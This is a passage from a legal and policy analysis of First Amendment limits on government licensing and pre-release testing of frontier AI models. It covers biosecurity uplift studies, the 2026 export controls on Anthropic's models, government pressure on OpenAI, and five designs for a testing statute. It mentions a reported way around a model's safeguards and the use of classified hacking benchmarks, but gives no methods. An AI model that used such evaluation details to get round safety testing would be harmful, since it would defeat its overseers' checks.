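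His use of Stewart's standard is also questionable. He wrote in his opinion that the article "could" speed up a weapons programme, but in his formal findings he wrote that it "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage" by speeding one up. He could say "immediate" only because he counted the faster progress as the damage. An AI agency would welcome that reading, because tests of dangerous abilities usually measure how much a model helps someone, not whether an attack will follow. But the reading would leave little of the strict test Stewart had in mind.

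No higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning. The newspaper *Press Connection* published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped its case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) on 1 October, and The Progressive ran the article as its November cover story. Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that the opinion still provides precedent for decisions on secrecy. The opinion does not bind other courts, however.

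### Deference on national security

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the ruling on teaching terrorist organisations about law, is more useful to the government because the Supreme Court did not demand proof of an imminent attack. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted in his opinion (available on Justia) that conclusions about such threats must often rest on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence". He relied on findings that Congress had written into the statute and on a State Department official's sworn statement. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the government had not shown that teaching people to petition the United Nations would help terrorists.

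Congress could do the same for AI by holding hearings, making findings about biological weapons and having security agencies explain them to the court. Judges would probably give those findings considerable weight, but they would not defer to the government on what the First Amendment means, as Roberts said.

Holder upheld a ban that covered only help given to designated groups or coordinated with them. Roberts wrote that the Court did not suggest Congress could restrict independent speech, even speech that benefited terrorists. A developer that offers a model to the public is not working with any terrorist group, so its release is closer to the independent speech that the ban left alone. The plaintiffs also did not need a licence to speak. Holder therefore helps the government show that a danger exists, but gives it much less support for requiring everyone to get approval.

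### The lawful uses of a refused model

When a court found a film obscene, the ban did not block any speech that the First Amendment protected. But an agency that refused to license a frontier model because of a few answers on pathogens would also keep people from using it to write a novel, translate a newspaper or look for a mistake in a proof. Even Warren's order left *The Progressive* free to publish everything except the secret passages.

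The Supreme Court has repeatedly rejected laws of this kind. In Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002), the government defended a ban on computer-generated images that appeared to show child sexual abuse, arguing in part that such images made it harder to prosecute people for images of real children. The Court answered that the government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech. Near v. Minnesota involved a similar problem because the state had closed a whole newspaper over some of its articles.

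Holder partly supports the government's position. The Court let Congress ban teaching lawful skills to terrorist organisations because they could use those skills for violence, and because help with their peaceful work frees resources for attacks. But those organisations had a record of killing people, while almost none of a language model's users are terrorists.

The better reply is that the refusal targets a capability, not a message, and need not be permanent. The developer can add safeguards and submit the model again, much as the Department of Energy offered to help *The Progressive* rewrite its article. Developers already respond to bad test results this way. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials measuring how much models help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists an uplift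 of 2.53 times for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Anthropic released that model under a stricter safety classification instead of withholding it.

This reply is fairly strong for a hosted model, if the law obliges the agency to approve the model once the safeguards work. It also lets the developer argue that if a filter on dangerous requests is enough, a ban on the whole model is not the least restrictive means, and the agency should have required the filter instead.

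Users can remove many safeguards from a model once its weights are published, so the developer may have to remove the knowledge itself. That could make the model worse for vaccine researchers, who need some of the same biology. The government has a better case for refusing such a release outright, because lesser measures may fail, but refusal also withholds more lawful speech, and a court would have to weigh that loss. The public could still use other models, but the Supreme Court gave little weight to the availability of other theatres when Chattanooga refused to host *Hair*.

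### What would a test have to prove?

Researchers often measure a model's danger by its "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked at computers on difficult problems relevant to biological weapons, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also did better than experts on three of the four problem sets for which expert scores were available.

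A judge could not infer from this that novices can now make a virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a physical laboratory to attempt harmless tasks that model the steps of building one. Four of the 77 with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference was not significant. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success by about 1.4, with a plausible range from a modest reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Both studies used models from mid-2025 or earlier, so neither shows what a current frontier model could do.

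Even a large uplift does not show how likely an attack is. Suppose one in 10,000 novices who tried to make a biological weapon would succeed without AI, and a model quadrupled that chance. Almost every attempt would still fail, so release would not "surely" lead to an attack by any given novice. But if 1,000 people tried, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.1 to 0.4. A court could consider that increase a compelling reason to act, even though the same evidence would fail Stewart's test.

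The table sets out what each standard would require and how far a result like the fourfold gain would go.

| Standard | What the government would have to prove | Value of a fourfold gain on computer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Speech integral to crime | The developer means to help a crime, or knows that a particular user plans one | Almost none, because it measures ability and not intent |
| Intermediate scrutiny, if the test is content-neutral | The danger is real and refusal would materially reduce it | Substantial, with evidence linking the tasks to physical harm |
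| Strict scrutiny, with Holder's deference on facts | The model adds to a grave danger, and no less restrictive measure would work | Good evidence of danger, but none that safeguards would fail |
| Warren's reading in The Progressive | The model would speed up weapon-making with knowledge not readily available elsewhere | Strong, if laboratory trials confirm it |
| Stewart's test | Release will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage | Far too little |
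| Brennan's test | Release must inevitably cause such an event, with proof before even a temporary ban | Far too little |

Under most of these standards, the agency would also have to show what the model adds to those already available. The 4.16 figure cannot show this, because Zhang and colleagues let participants use several models together. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial closer to what a court would need. Before releasing Beam, the company tested whether the model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than the Chinese model Kimi K3 did. If the two helped equally, refusing to license Beam would have prevented little harm.

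But the trial was small, had an extreme outlier and included no laboratory work, and the company acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant. Reflection still concluded that neither model gave novices material help, although a test this weak could easily miss a real effect. An agency might reasonably want better evidence before allowing a release. Under the full Freedman safeguards, however, the government has the burden of proof, so the developer could release the model if the test was inconclusive.

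## Did the federal reviews and export order of 2026 amount to licensing?

In June 2026 the federal government took two frontier models off the market by requiring a licence under export law. It did not have to prove to a judge that the models were dangerous. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any intention of licensing AI models.

### The executive order of 2 June

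Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a review of new models. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and help it choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early.

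The 30-day limit is weaker than it seems because it runs only until the trusted partners get the model. The order doesn't say how long the public might have to wait after that.

Section 3 of the order also provides that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore interprets the order as stopping short of formal licensing. But the disclaimer covers only Section 3. Section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws and gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court. The Commerce Department could therefore still use export law, and a developer could not sue to hold the President to the disclaimer.

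### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from cybersecurity tasks. According to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by Newstimes, the company now needed a licence to send either model abroad or to give any "foreign person" access to it, wherever that person was. Violations could bring civil and criminal penalties.

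The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government argued that the risk was urgent and that it had first sought a voluntary pause. An official told the news site Axios that another company had reported a way around the safeguards, and that the administration had asked Anthropic, without success, to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The official wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within weeks. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called the weakness grave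 and the export control a reluctant last resort.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the danger. The company said the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It also said the letter gave no details of the government's concern. Outsiders cannot easily tell who was right, because the government never published its evidence.

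On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, writing that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). On 30 June he withdrew the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 gradually and said it would coordinate with the government on wider access to Mythos 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

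### The licence's standard, deadline and review

The Commerce Department often uses such "is informed" letters to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. Most have covered dealings with specific customers, such as those in the Chinese chip industry. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

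The letter set no standard for granting a licence, and Rozenshtein calls it "standardless". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions the letter cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other allows a licence requirement where there is an "unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence will get the item. Both concern when the department may require a licence, and neither obliges it to grant one.

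Two House Democrats and two House Republicans raised the same problem on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked Lutnick what criteria would end the restriction, how long a decision would take and who would make it. They also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

The requirement also had no deadline, since it applied "until further notice". The general export rules give officials 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, much like the timetable that two Ninth Circuit judges rejected in their withdrawn Bernstein opinion. The Export Control Reform Act excludes export decisions from the ordinary judicial review of agencies. Anthropic could still have argued in court that the letter violated the Constitution or exceeded the statute, but not only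 that it was unreasonable.

If the First Amendment licensing cases applied, the letter would almost certainly fail. Anthropic had none of the protections that helped save Chicago's park permits, such as listed grounds for refusal and a fixed deadline. Freedman also allows a brief restraint only to preserve the status quo, whereas the letter removed a model that the public was already using. The Commerce Department had not gone to court after 18 days, while the customs officials in Thirty-Seven Photographs had 14 days to do so.

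An emergency might excuse the lack of a hearing on the first day, but it does not explain why the government gave no criteria or end date over the following two weeks. Daily talks may have resolved the dispute faster than a lawsuit would have, but a company that regains its product by negotiating with officials has good reason to stay on friendly terms with them. Justice Brennan worried about this kind of dependence in Lakewood.

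After the controls ended, Lutnick wrote on social media that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). He did not offer this as a legal test, but if it were one, it would be no clearer than "the best interest of the community", the ground on which Chattanooga refused to stage *Hair*.

### Was it a licence to speak?

The letter literally required a licence, and Lutnick's decision to admit some partners took the kind of judgment the Supreme Court described in the *Hair* case. A court would still have to find that the requirement was closely tied to expression. Export law covers so many goods that it resembles a building code, and the government said it was worried about computer attacks. In Washington, D.C., the government could also rely on *Green*, where the court found no such tie between expression and the ban on breaking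 copyright locks.

But the department named two language models from one company rather than applying a general rule to many kinds of exporter. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Because there were not many applicants to compare, as there are for building permits, a judge could compare the company only with others that had received no letter, and that comparison suggested unequal treatment.

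The government would also say that it never stopped Americans from using the models, and that Anthropic chose to cut them off. But the company had little choice, because it had 90 minutes' notice and faced possible criminal penalties. The letter also covered foreign students and workers living in the United States, who generally have free-speech rights there.

A judge might never have reached these questions, because courts usually decide cases on statutory grounds if they can. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, argues that the statute was a poor fit. Export rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but a Fable user sees only its answers, never its weights or code. Mayer Brown adds that the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed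 a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because the rules do not treat potential access to technology as a release. Rozenshtein offers the government a better theory, that some outputs are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to use hacking tools. He considers the authority for the order at least plausible. But under his theory, the department would have to explain why it restricted the whole model, including answers about poetry and tax law.

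### The law on informal pressure

A government can also restrain speech without issuing any order. In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of publications it considered objectionable for young people. The commission thanked him in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what he had done. The distributor stopped selling the listed titles, and four publishers sued.

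The Supreme Court rejected the state's argument that the distributor was free to ignore the commission. The commission could not ban books, but the Court reasoned that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" to prosecute them. Brennan, writing for the majority, called the system a prior restraint, although the books were already on sale. The system had no clear standard and did not provide for a judge to review the lists. Brennan still allowed officials to consult a distributor privately if they were genuinely helping him to obey the law.

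NRA v. Vullo (2024) brought this rule up to date. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had offered to overlook an insurer's legal violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed. An official may criticise a group and urge others to avoid it, but may not threaten them in order to punish or suppress its speech. The Court considered four things:

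- the official's choice of words and tone
- whether the official had regulatory power over the recipient
- whether the recipient took the message as a threat
- whether the official referred to adverse consequences

### OpenAI's limited preview

On 26 June, while Anthropic's general customers were still cut off, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked it to limit the launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

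Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) collects these statements and argues that they show a licensing regime that is voluntary in name only. Under *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*, that argument depends on three points.

On the public record, a court could well find that the government implicitly threatened OpenAI. Nobody has published evidence of an explicit threat, but Bantam Books does not require one. By the official's own account to Axios, the government asked Anthropic to pause, Anthropic did not, and the licence requirement followed. Another developer that received a request two weeks later could reasonably expect the same treatment. The official's power over the company and the obvious consequences of refusing also favour OpenAI, although the request's polite wording favours the government.

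OpenAI's statement shows that the government's request caused the delay, but not that OpenAI complied because it feared punishment. The company might have shared the security concern or wanted the government's goodwill. It called the limited launch a "short-term step" and the strongest path to wider availability, which could describe either voluntary cooperation or reluctant compliance with an order. Emails between OpenAI and the government might show why it complied, but only a lawsuit or a voluntary disclosure is likely to produce them.

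The government also has evidence that Anthropic consented. Lutnick wrote in a letter of 26 June that the company "has committed to work with" the government on releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). But Anthropic made that commitment while the government was still blocking its models, so it is weak evidence that the company consented freely. Anthropic's decision to let the government test Fable's safeguards before the dispute is better evidence. The company also says that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute. It had therefore agreed to testing, but not to this kind of veto.

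The case against the government is weakest on whether officials targeted expression. Vullo concerned an attempt to punish a group for its views, and the Rhode Island commission in Bantam Books objected to the content of books. Here, officials were concerned about computer security, and nothing public suggests that they disliked any of GPT-5.6's output on politics. A developer would first have to persuade a court that the release was speech. It could then argue that delaying a release suppresses speech whatever the motive, and that Bantam Books condemned the commission's lack of standards and court review as well as its objections to content.

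Anthropic could also have argued that the government was punishing it for its criticism. In February and March 2026 the administration had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products, after the company publicly refused to drop limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that these actions were unlawful retaliation. The court cited Vullo in rejecting the government's claim that a contract dispute involved no protected speech.

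A court might treat the earlier retaliation as evidence of the motive for the export letter, though that ruling did not concern the letter. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter as proof that his department had been right to expel Anthropic. But the letter came from another department and followed a specific security report, which Anthropic later said came from researchers at Amazon, one of its major investors. In the supply-chain case, the government's documents repeatedly cited the company's public statements. No comparable document about the export decision has become public, so retaliation would be harder to prove.

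### The framework that nobody has published

In early August, officials gave leading AI companies an overview of the framework that the executive order required. Developers could volunteer a model for up to 30 days of review before its public release, and the government would test its hacking abilities with a classified benchmark. Techdirt, citing Axios, reports that open models will be excluded. If so, the framework covers only hosted models, which have the stronger claim to First Amendment protection, and leaves out open models, which developers cannot recall.

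Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from left and right also urged the White House to publish it. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that they include a seven-page document dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite a September agreement between the two sides.

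The government relied on exemptions for classified information, information that other statutes protect, and internal or privileged communications. The last exemption looks doubtful for any document that officials also gave to companies, because it normally covers only communications within the government. The classification claim is stronger, since publishing the details of a hacking test could help people train a model to pass it.

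Secrecy matters much more if the framework is mandatory in practice. A classified threshold would do little to satisfy Lakewood, because a developer cannot hold an official to a limit it has never seen. But if developers can decline the review without suffering for it, they do not need permission, and Lakewood does not apply.

Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) asserts that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. That claim goes beyond the public evidence about the August framework, which does not show that any company has declined a review or that the government has punished one for declining. The export letter still gives developers reason to worry. If a company skipped the review and promptly received its own export letter, the argument that the framework is a licence would become very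 strong.

Choosing trusted partners creates another opportunity for favouritism, even if the tests are purely technical. Conner imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. The executive order ties early access to innovation and the security of critical infrastructure, which would make that choice hard to defend, but outsiders cannot check whether the framework keeps to those purposes. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review.

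### Who could sue?

A developer has the clearest right to sue because it receives the order or request, but it may decide not to. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the letter arrived, and each day in court would have been another day without its best products. A developer will also need the same officials' cooperation for its next model. Companies do sometimes sue, as Anthropic did in the supply-chain case, but there the government was trying to cut it off from all federal work. In the export dispute, negotiation offered a quicker resolution.

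Customers have less to lose by antagonising the government. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in Washington, D.C. on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers and interfered with the company's contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that the models were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from some economic sanctions.

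Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court with no order to block. Legion could invoke an exception for disputes too short to litigate and likely to recur. Eighteen days is short, but Legion would need to show a reasonable expectation that the government would cut it off again.

Ordinary users could rely on Bantam Books, where the Court let publishers sue over threats made to their distributor. The Court recognised that a distributor who loses a few titles may not think a lawsuit worthwhile. But in Murthy v. Missouri (2024) it denied standing to social media users who blamed federal pressure for the removal of their posts, because the platforms had their own reasons for removing material and the users could not show that official pressure was likely to harm them again. A GPT-5.6 user could prove the cause of the delay more easily, since OpenAI announced that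 it was acting at the government's request. After the general release, though, the user would find it just as hard to show a future injury.

Damages are not a realistic alternative. The NRA could seek them from Vullo because a federal statute allows such suits against state officials. No equivalent statute covers federal officials, and in Egbert v. Boule (2022) the Supreme Court declined to create a damages claim for First Amendment retaliation. An administration that delays a model's release for a few weeks and then relents may therefore never have to defend the delay in court.

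## Which testing designs would survive, and how could one be drafted to survive?

In early June 2026, before their negotiations with the government over releases, Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed a federal statute. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026) contrasts the two plans, which disagreed about whether the government should be able to stop a release. OpenAI's plan would require developers to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal unit that evaluates frontier models. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic's plan, which resembles aircraft certification, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

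If a court holds that releasing a model has some First Amendment protection, a testing law's survival will depend largely on its design.

### Five designs

- **(a)** The developer runs specified tests, publishes the results and releases the model when it likes.
- **(b)** The developer submits the model and waits 30 days. It may then release the model unless the agency has objected on a ground listed in the statute. After an objection, the developer has to sue.
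- **(c)** The developer needs the agency's approval. The agency must refuse a model that poses an "unreasonable risk", and has no deadline.
- **(d)** The developer may release the model unless the government persuades a court to issue a blocking order.
- **(e)** The developer needs a certificate from a private auditor, and the statute provides no appeal.

The table shows how each testing design would fare under all of Freedman's safeguards (for officials who judge content), under Thomas (for content-neutral permits closely tied to expression) and under O'Brien alone.

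| | (a) Publish | (b) Wait | (c) Approval | (d) Court order | (e) Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission needed | No | Only after an objection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Standard | Specified tests | Listed grounds | "Unreasonable risk" | Listed grounds | Auditor's own methods |
| Deadline | None needed | 30 days | None | Set by the court | None |
| Effect of silence | Release lawful | Release lawful | Release unlawful | Release lawful | Release unlawful |
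| Burden of proof | Government, if it prosecutes | Developer | Developer | Government | Developer |
| Court review | In a prosecution | If the developer sues | If the developer sues | Before any order | None provided |
| Full Freedman | Not triggered | Fails, but easy to repair | Fails | Passes if the court is prompt | Fails |
| Thomas | Not triggered | Probably passes | Probably fails | Passes | Fails |
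| O'Brien alone | Probably passes | Probably passes | Could pass | Probably passes | Could pass |
| Closest bill | FRONTIER Act (reports) | None | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act (emergency orders) | FRONTIER Act (outside assessments) |

Even under a design that passes Freedman, the government would still need a lawful ground for stopping the model.

### Reasons for the verdicts

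Design (a) requires no license, so a challenger would have to attack the duty to publish. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A duty to publish a score on a hacking test would be easier to defend because the score is more plainly factual. A duty to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable is closer to compelled opinion, though Congress could reduce that problem by having developers file the explanation privately with the agency. The practical weakness is that the developer controls the evidence. Khan points out that under OpenAI's plan a laboratory would write its own safety framework, report on its own compliance and choose what to redact.

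Design (b) prevents an official from blocking a model's release by doing nothing, as officials could in Maryland and Dallas. It fails the full Freedman test because the developer has to go to court after an objection. Congress could fix this by adding one clause under which an objection lapses unless the agency sues within a few days and proves its case.

The 30-day wait also needs a justification, even if the agency never objects. In American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee v. Dearborn (2005), the Sixth Circuit struck down a Michigan city's rule requiring people to apply for a march permit 30 days ahead. The Supreme Court had already rejected an Ohio village's permit rule for door-to-door canvassers in Watchtower v. Stratton (2002), although the village gave a free permit to anyone who filled in the form. Delaying the release of a model that took months to build does less harm than delaying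 a protest about yesterday's news by the same month. Still, the government would have to show that it uses the month for testing, and the wait should end as soon as the tests do.

Design (c) has none of Freedman's safeguards. Under Thomas, "unreasonable risk" might pass as a standard, but the missing deadline is harder to defend, because if an official never decides, a court has no refusal to review. The design could survive under O'Brien alone, which does not examine procedure.

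Design (d) comes closest to what Freedman asked for, since the government has to sue and prove its case. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, the developer instead has to challenge an order that the Secretary of Commerce has already made. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, the Attorney General could sue in Washington, but that suit would only enforce the order. Design (d) fails in practice if the government learns of a model only on the day of its release, so it needs the advance notice in design (b).

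### Private auditors as licensors

A court would probably treat a private auditor's refusal to certify as a government restraint, even though no official makes the decision, because the statute makes release unlawful without the certificate. In Engdahl v. City of Kenosha (1970), a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked a similar arrangement, an ordinance that used the film industry's own ratings to keep minors out of certain films. The city did not know what standards the raters used, if they used any. An auditor that chose its own methods would create the same problem, and design (e) provides no appeal to correct its mistakes.

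The assessor's incentives matter too. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected against catastrophe, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. The House bill does not list excessive strictness as a ground for revocation. This does little harm while assessors only give advice. If they could veto a release, they would have the same incentive that Justice Brennan saw in film censors to refuse approval when in doubt.

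Auditors, however, have a financial incentive to be lenient, because developers can take their business elsewhere. The bill would require rules on conflicts of interest. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the head of Congress's audit office would also report every year on whether the assessors were independent of the AI industry. Competition between auditors makes censorship less likely, since a developer refused by one can try another, but it also lets the most lenient auditor set the effective standard. Khan counts only about five frontier laboratories and suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch.

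A single private body would prevent developers from choosing among examiners. One proposal is an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a nonprofit corporation that regulates American securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Developers would have to join, and the body would examine their models before release and monitor them afterwards. Developers could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court, which makes this version stronger than design (e).

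Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, lists Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among supporters of such a regulator, but argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires officers who wield executive power to be appointed through a set process, often including Senate confirmation, and FINRA enforces federal law without any such officers. This is an advocate's position and not settled law, since Morgan's employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, has made the same argument in a brief supporting a challenge to FINRA. In Alpine Securities v. FINRA (2024), the D.C. Circuit ruled more narrowly, stopping FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC had reviewed the expulsion.

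Congress could avoid most of these problems by having private laboratories run the tests and report the results to an agency. The agency would then have to approve the model or sue.

### How long would design (c) take?

The statute in design (c) sets no deadline, so the timetable below rests on assumptions. The fast version assumes 30 days of testing (the limit in Executive Order 14409), a 14-day decision (as in Chicago's park rules), a week for the developer to file and a 60-day judgment (as in the customs cases). The slower version assumes an eight-week laboratory trial, like the one Hong and colleagues ran with novices, and a 30-day decision, like the Dallas police chief's. The developer then has two weeks to file and the court has four months to rule, which is how long the first ruling took in the Maryland film case that Freedman cited.

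| Stage | Fast (days) | Slower (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 30 | 56 |
| Agency decision | 14 | 30 |
| Developer files suit | 7 | 14 |
| Court judgment | 60 | 120 |
| **Total** | **111** | **220** |
| Time before a court has the case | 51 | 100 |

Even the fast version would take about as long to reach a court as the 50 to 57 days the Supreme Court rejected in Chicago's film case. In total, it would take well over the 74 days allowed for customs seizures. The health-claims ruling that tolerated 540 days concerned commercial speech. The slower version also assumes that the developer wins in the first court and the government does not appeal.

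Testing is the easiest stage to move earlier. Freedman let a state accept films early enough to finish any court case before the planned opening, and an agency could similarly test a model before its developer was ready to release it. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes a scheme based on aircraft certification that would start even earlier. A developer would need the regulator's authorisation to train a very large model. During training, the regulator and the developer would jointly list requirements for the model, and the developer would plan experiments to show that it met each one. The experiments would take place after training.

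This would save time, but an official could easily use a list of requirements negotiated for one model to favour a friendly company. The design would be less vulnerable to a Lakewood challenge if the official had to choose requirements from a published list, by a published rule.

Suppose the agency finishes its main tests on a nearly final model before the planned release date. It then has 14 days to check the finished version and either approve it or sue, and the court has 60 days to decide. Release is delayed by at most 74 days, the same limit as in the customs case. The final check is necessary because late changes in training can alter what a model will do.

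### Standards that go out of date

A precise test satisfies Lakewood better than a vague one, but it becomes outdated sooner. Congress could define the harm in the statute and let the agency name the current test in a regulation. But federal agencies make regulations slowly. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to review a proposed rule, 30 to 60 days for public comment, and up to 90 more for OMB to review the final version. That is up to 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule or answer comments. An agency that wants to send developers a standard questionnaire also needs clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher say clearance takes up to 208 days, although the steps they list total 268 with OMB's final review included.

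They want Congress to exempt AI approval rules from all of this. Khan is more cautious. She argues that the most technically capable companies can influence an agency that is free to revise its own standards, and that public comment and a duty to give reasons protect against this.

Khan's argument is stronger where a rule licenses speech, because published, settled standards protect applicants from favouritism. Congress could drop the OMB reviews and keep a 30-day comment period. It could also let the agency change a test at once to address a newly discovered danger, but the change would expire unless the agency confirmed it after taking comments.

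Under the FRONTIER Act, if Commerce raised the bill's computing or revenue thresholds, the change would take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to later obligations. An AI testing law could use a shorter period, but it should likewise apply each new test only to models submitted afterwards, so that an official could not see a model's results and then change the test to fail it. Congress can also force itself to revisit the whole scheme by setting an expiry date. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate would end its testing programme after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

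The order in which provisions take effect also matters, because officials will have to decide without a standard if the approval requirement starts before the first tests exist. Khan warns that overriding state laws before the federal system works would leave a period with neither. Defining the terms may take years. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring critical infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents, and four years later the incidents it covers still had no settled definition.

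### Secret tests and technical evidence

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists basic points that the unpublished federal framework leaves unclear, including which models it covers and who may read it. Some secrecy is reasonable, since people might learn something dangerous from the test questions.

A statute could require the agency to publish which ability it tests, how it scores the test and what score leads to refusal, while keeping the individual questions secret. Lawyers and experts with security clearance could inspect the questions on the developer's behalf, and an independent laboratory could repeat the test. But Khan notes that the government lacks usable systems for clearances and data-sharing in model evaluations, and thinks this may be a bigger obstacle than gathering the intelligence.

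The government should also expect to justify a refusal largely with public evidence. In TikTok v. Garland, the Supreme Court said it relied on the public record, not the classified material the government had filed.

Judges would have to assess the results quickly, without being biologists or security engineers. They can appoint their own experts under the Federal Rules of Evidence, and Congress could send all these cases to one court so that its judges gained experience. It would help more if the statute did not ask them to decide whether a model is safe, since even the model's developer cannot answer that question. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that government approval would give a false sense of security when developers cannot predict their own models' failures.

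The criticism applies less to a law that tests whether a model can break into a specified network or exceed a published score. A judge can decide that from the test records. The judge would still have to decide whether the result justified keeping the model from the public, but both sides would be arguing about the same result. AEI's other objection is that established companies can bear the cost of approval more easily than startups. A small developer may also be unable to afford a lawsuit, which is another reason to make the government go to court.

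### Drafting for the strictest test

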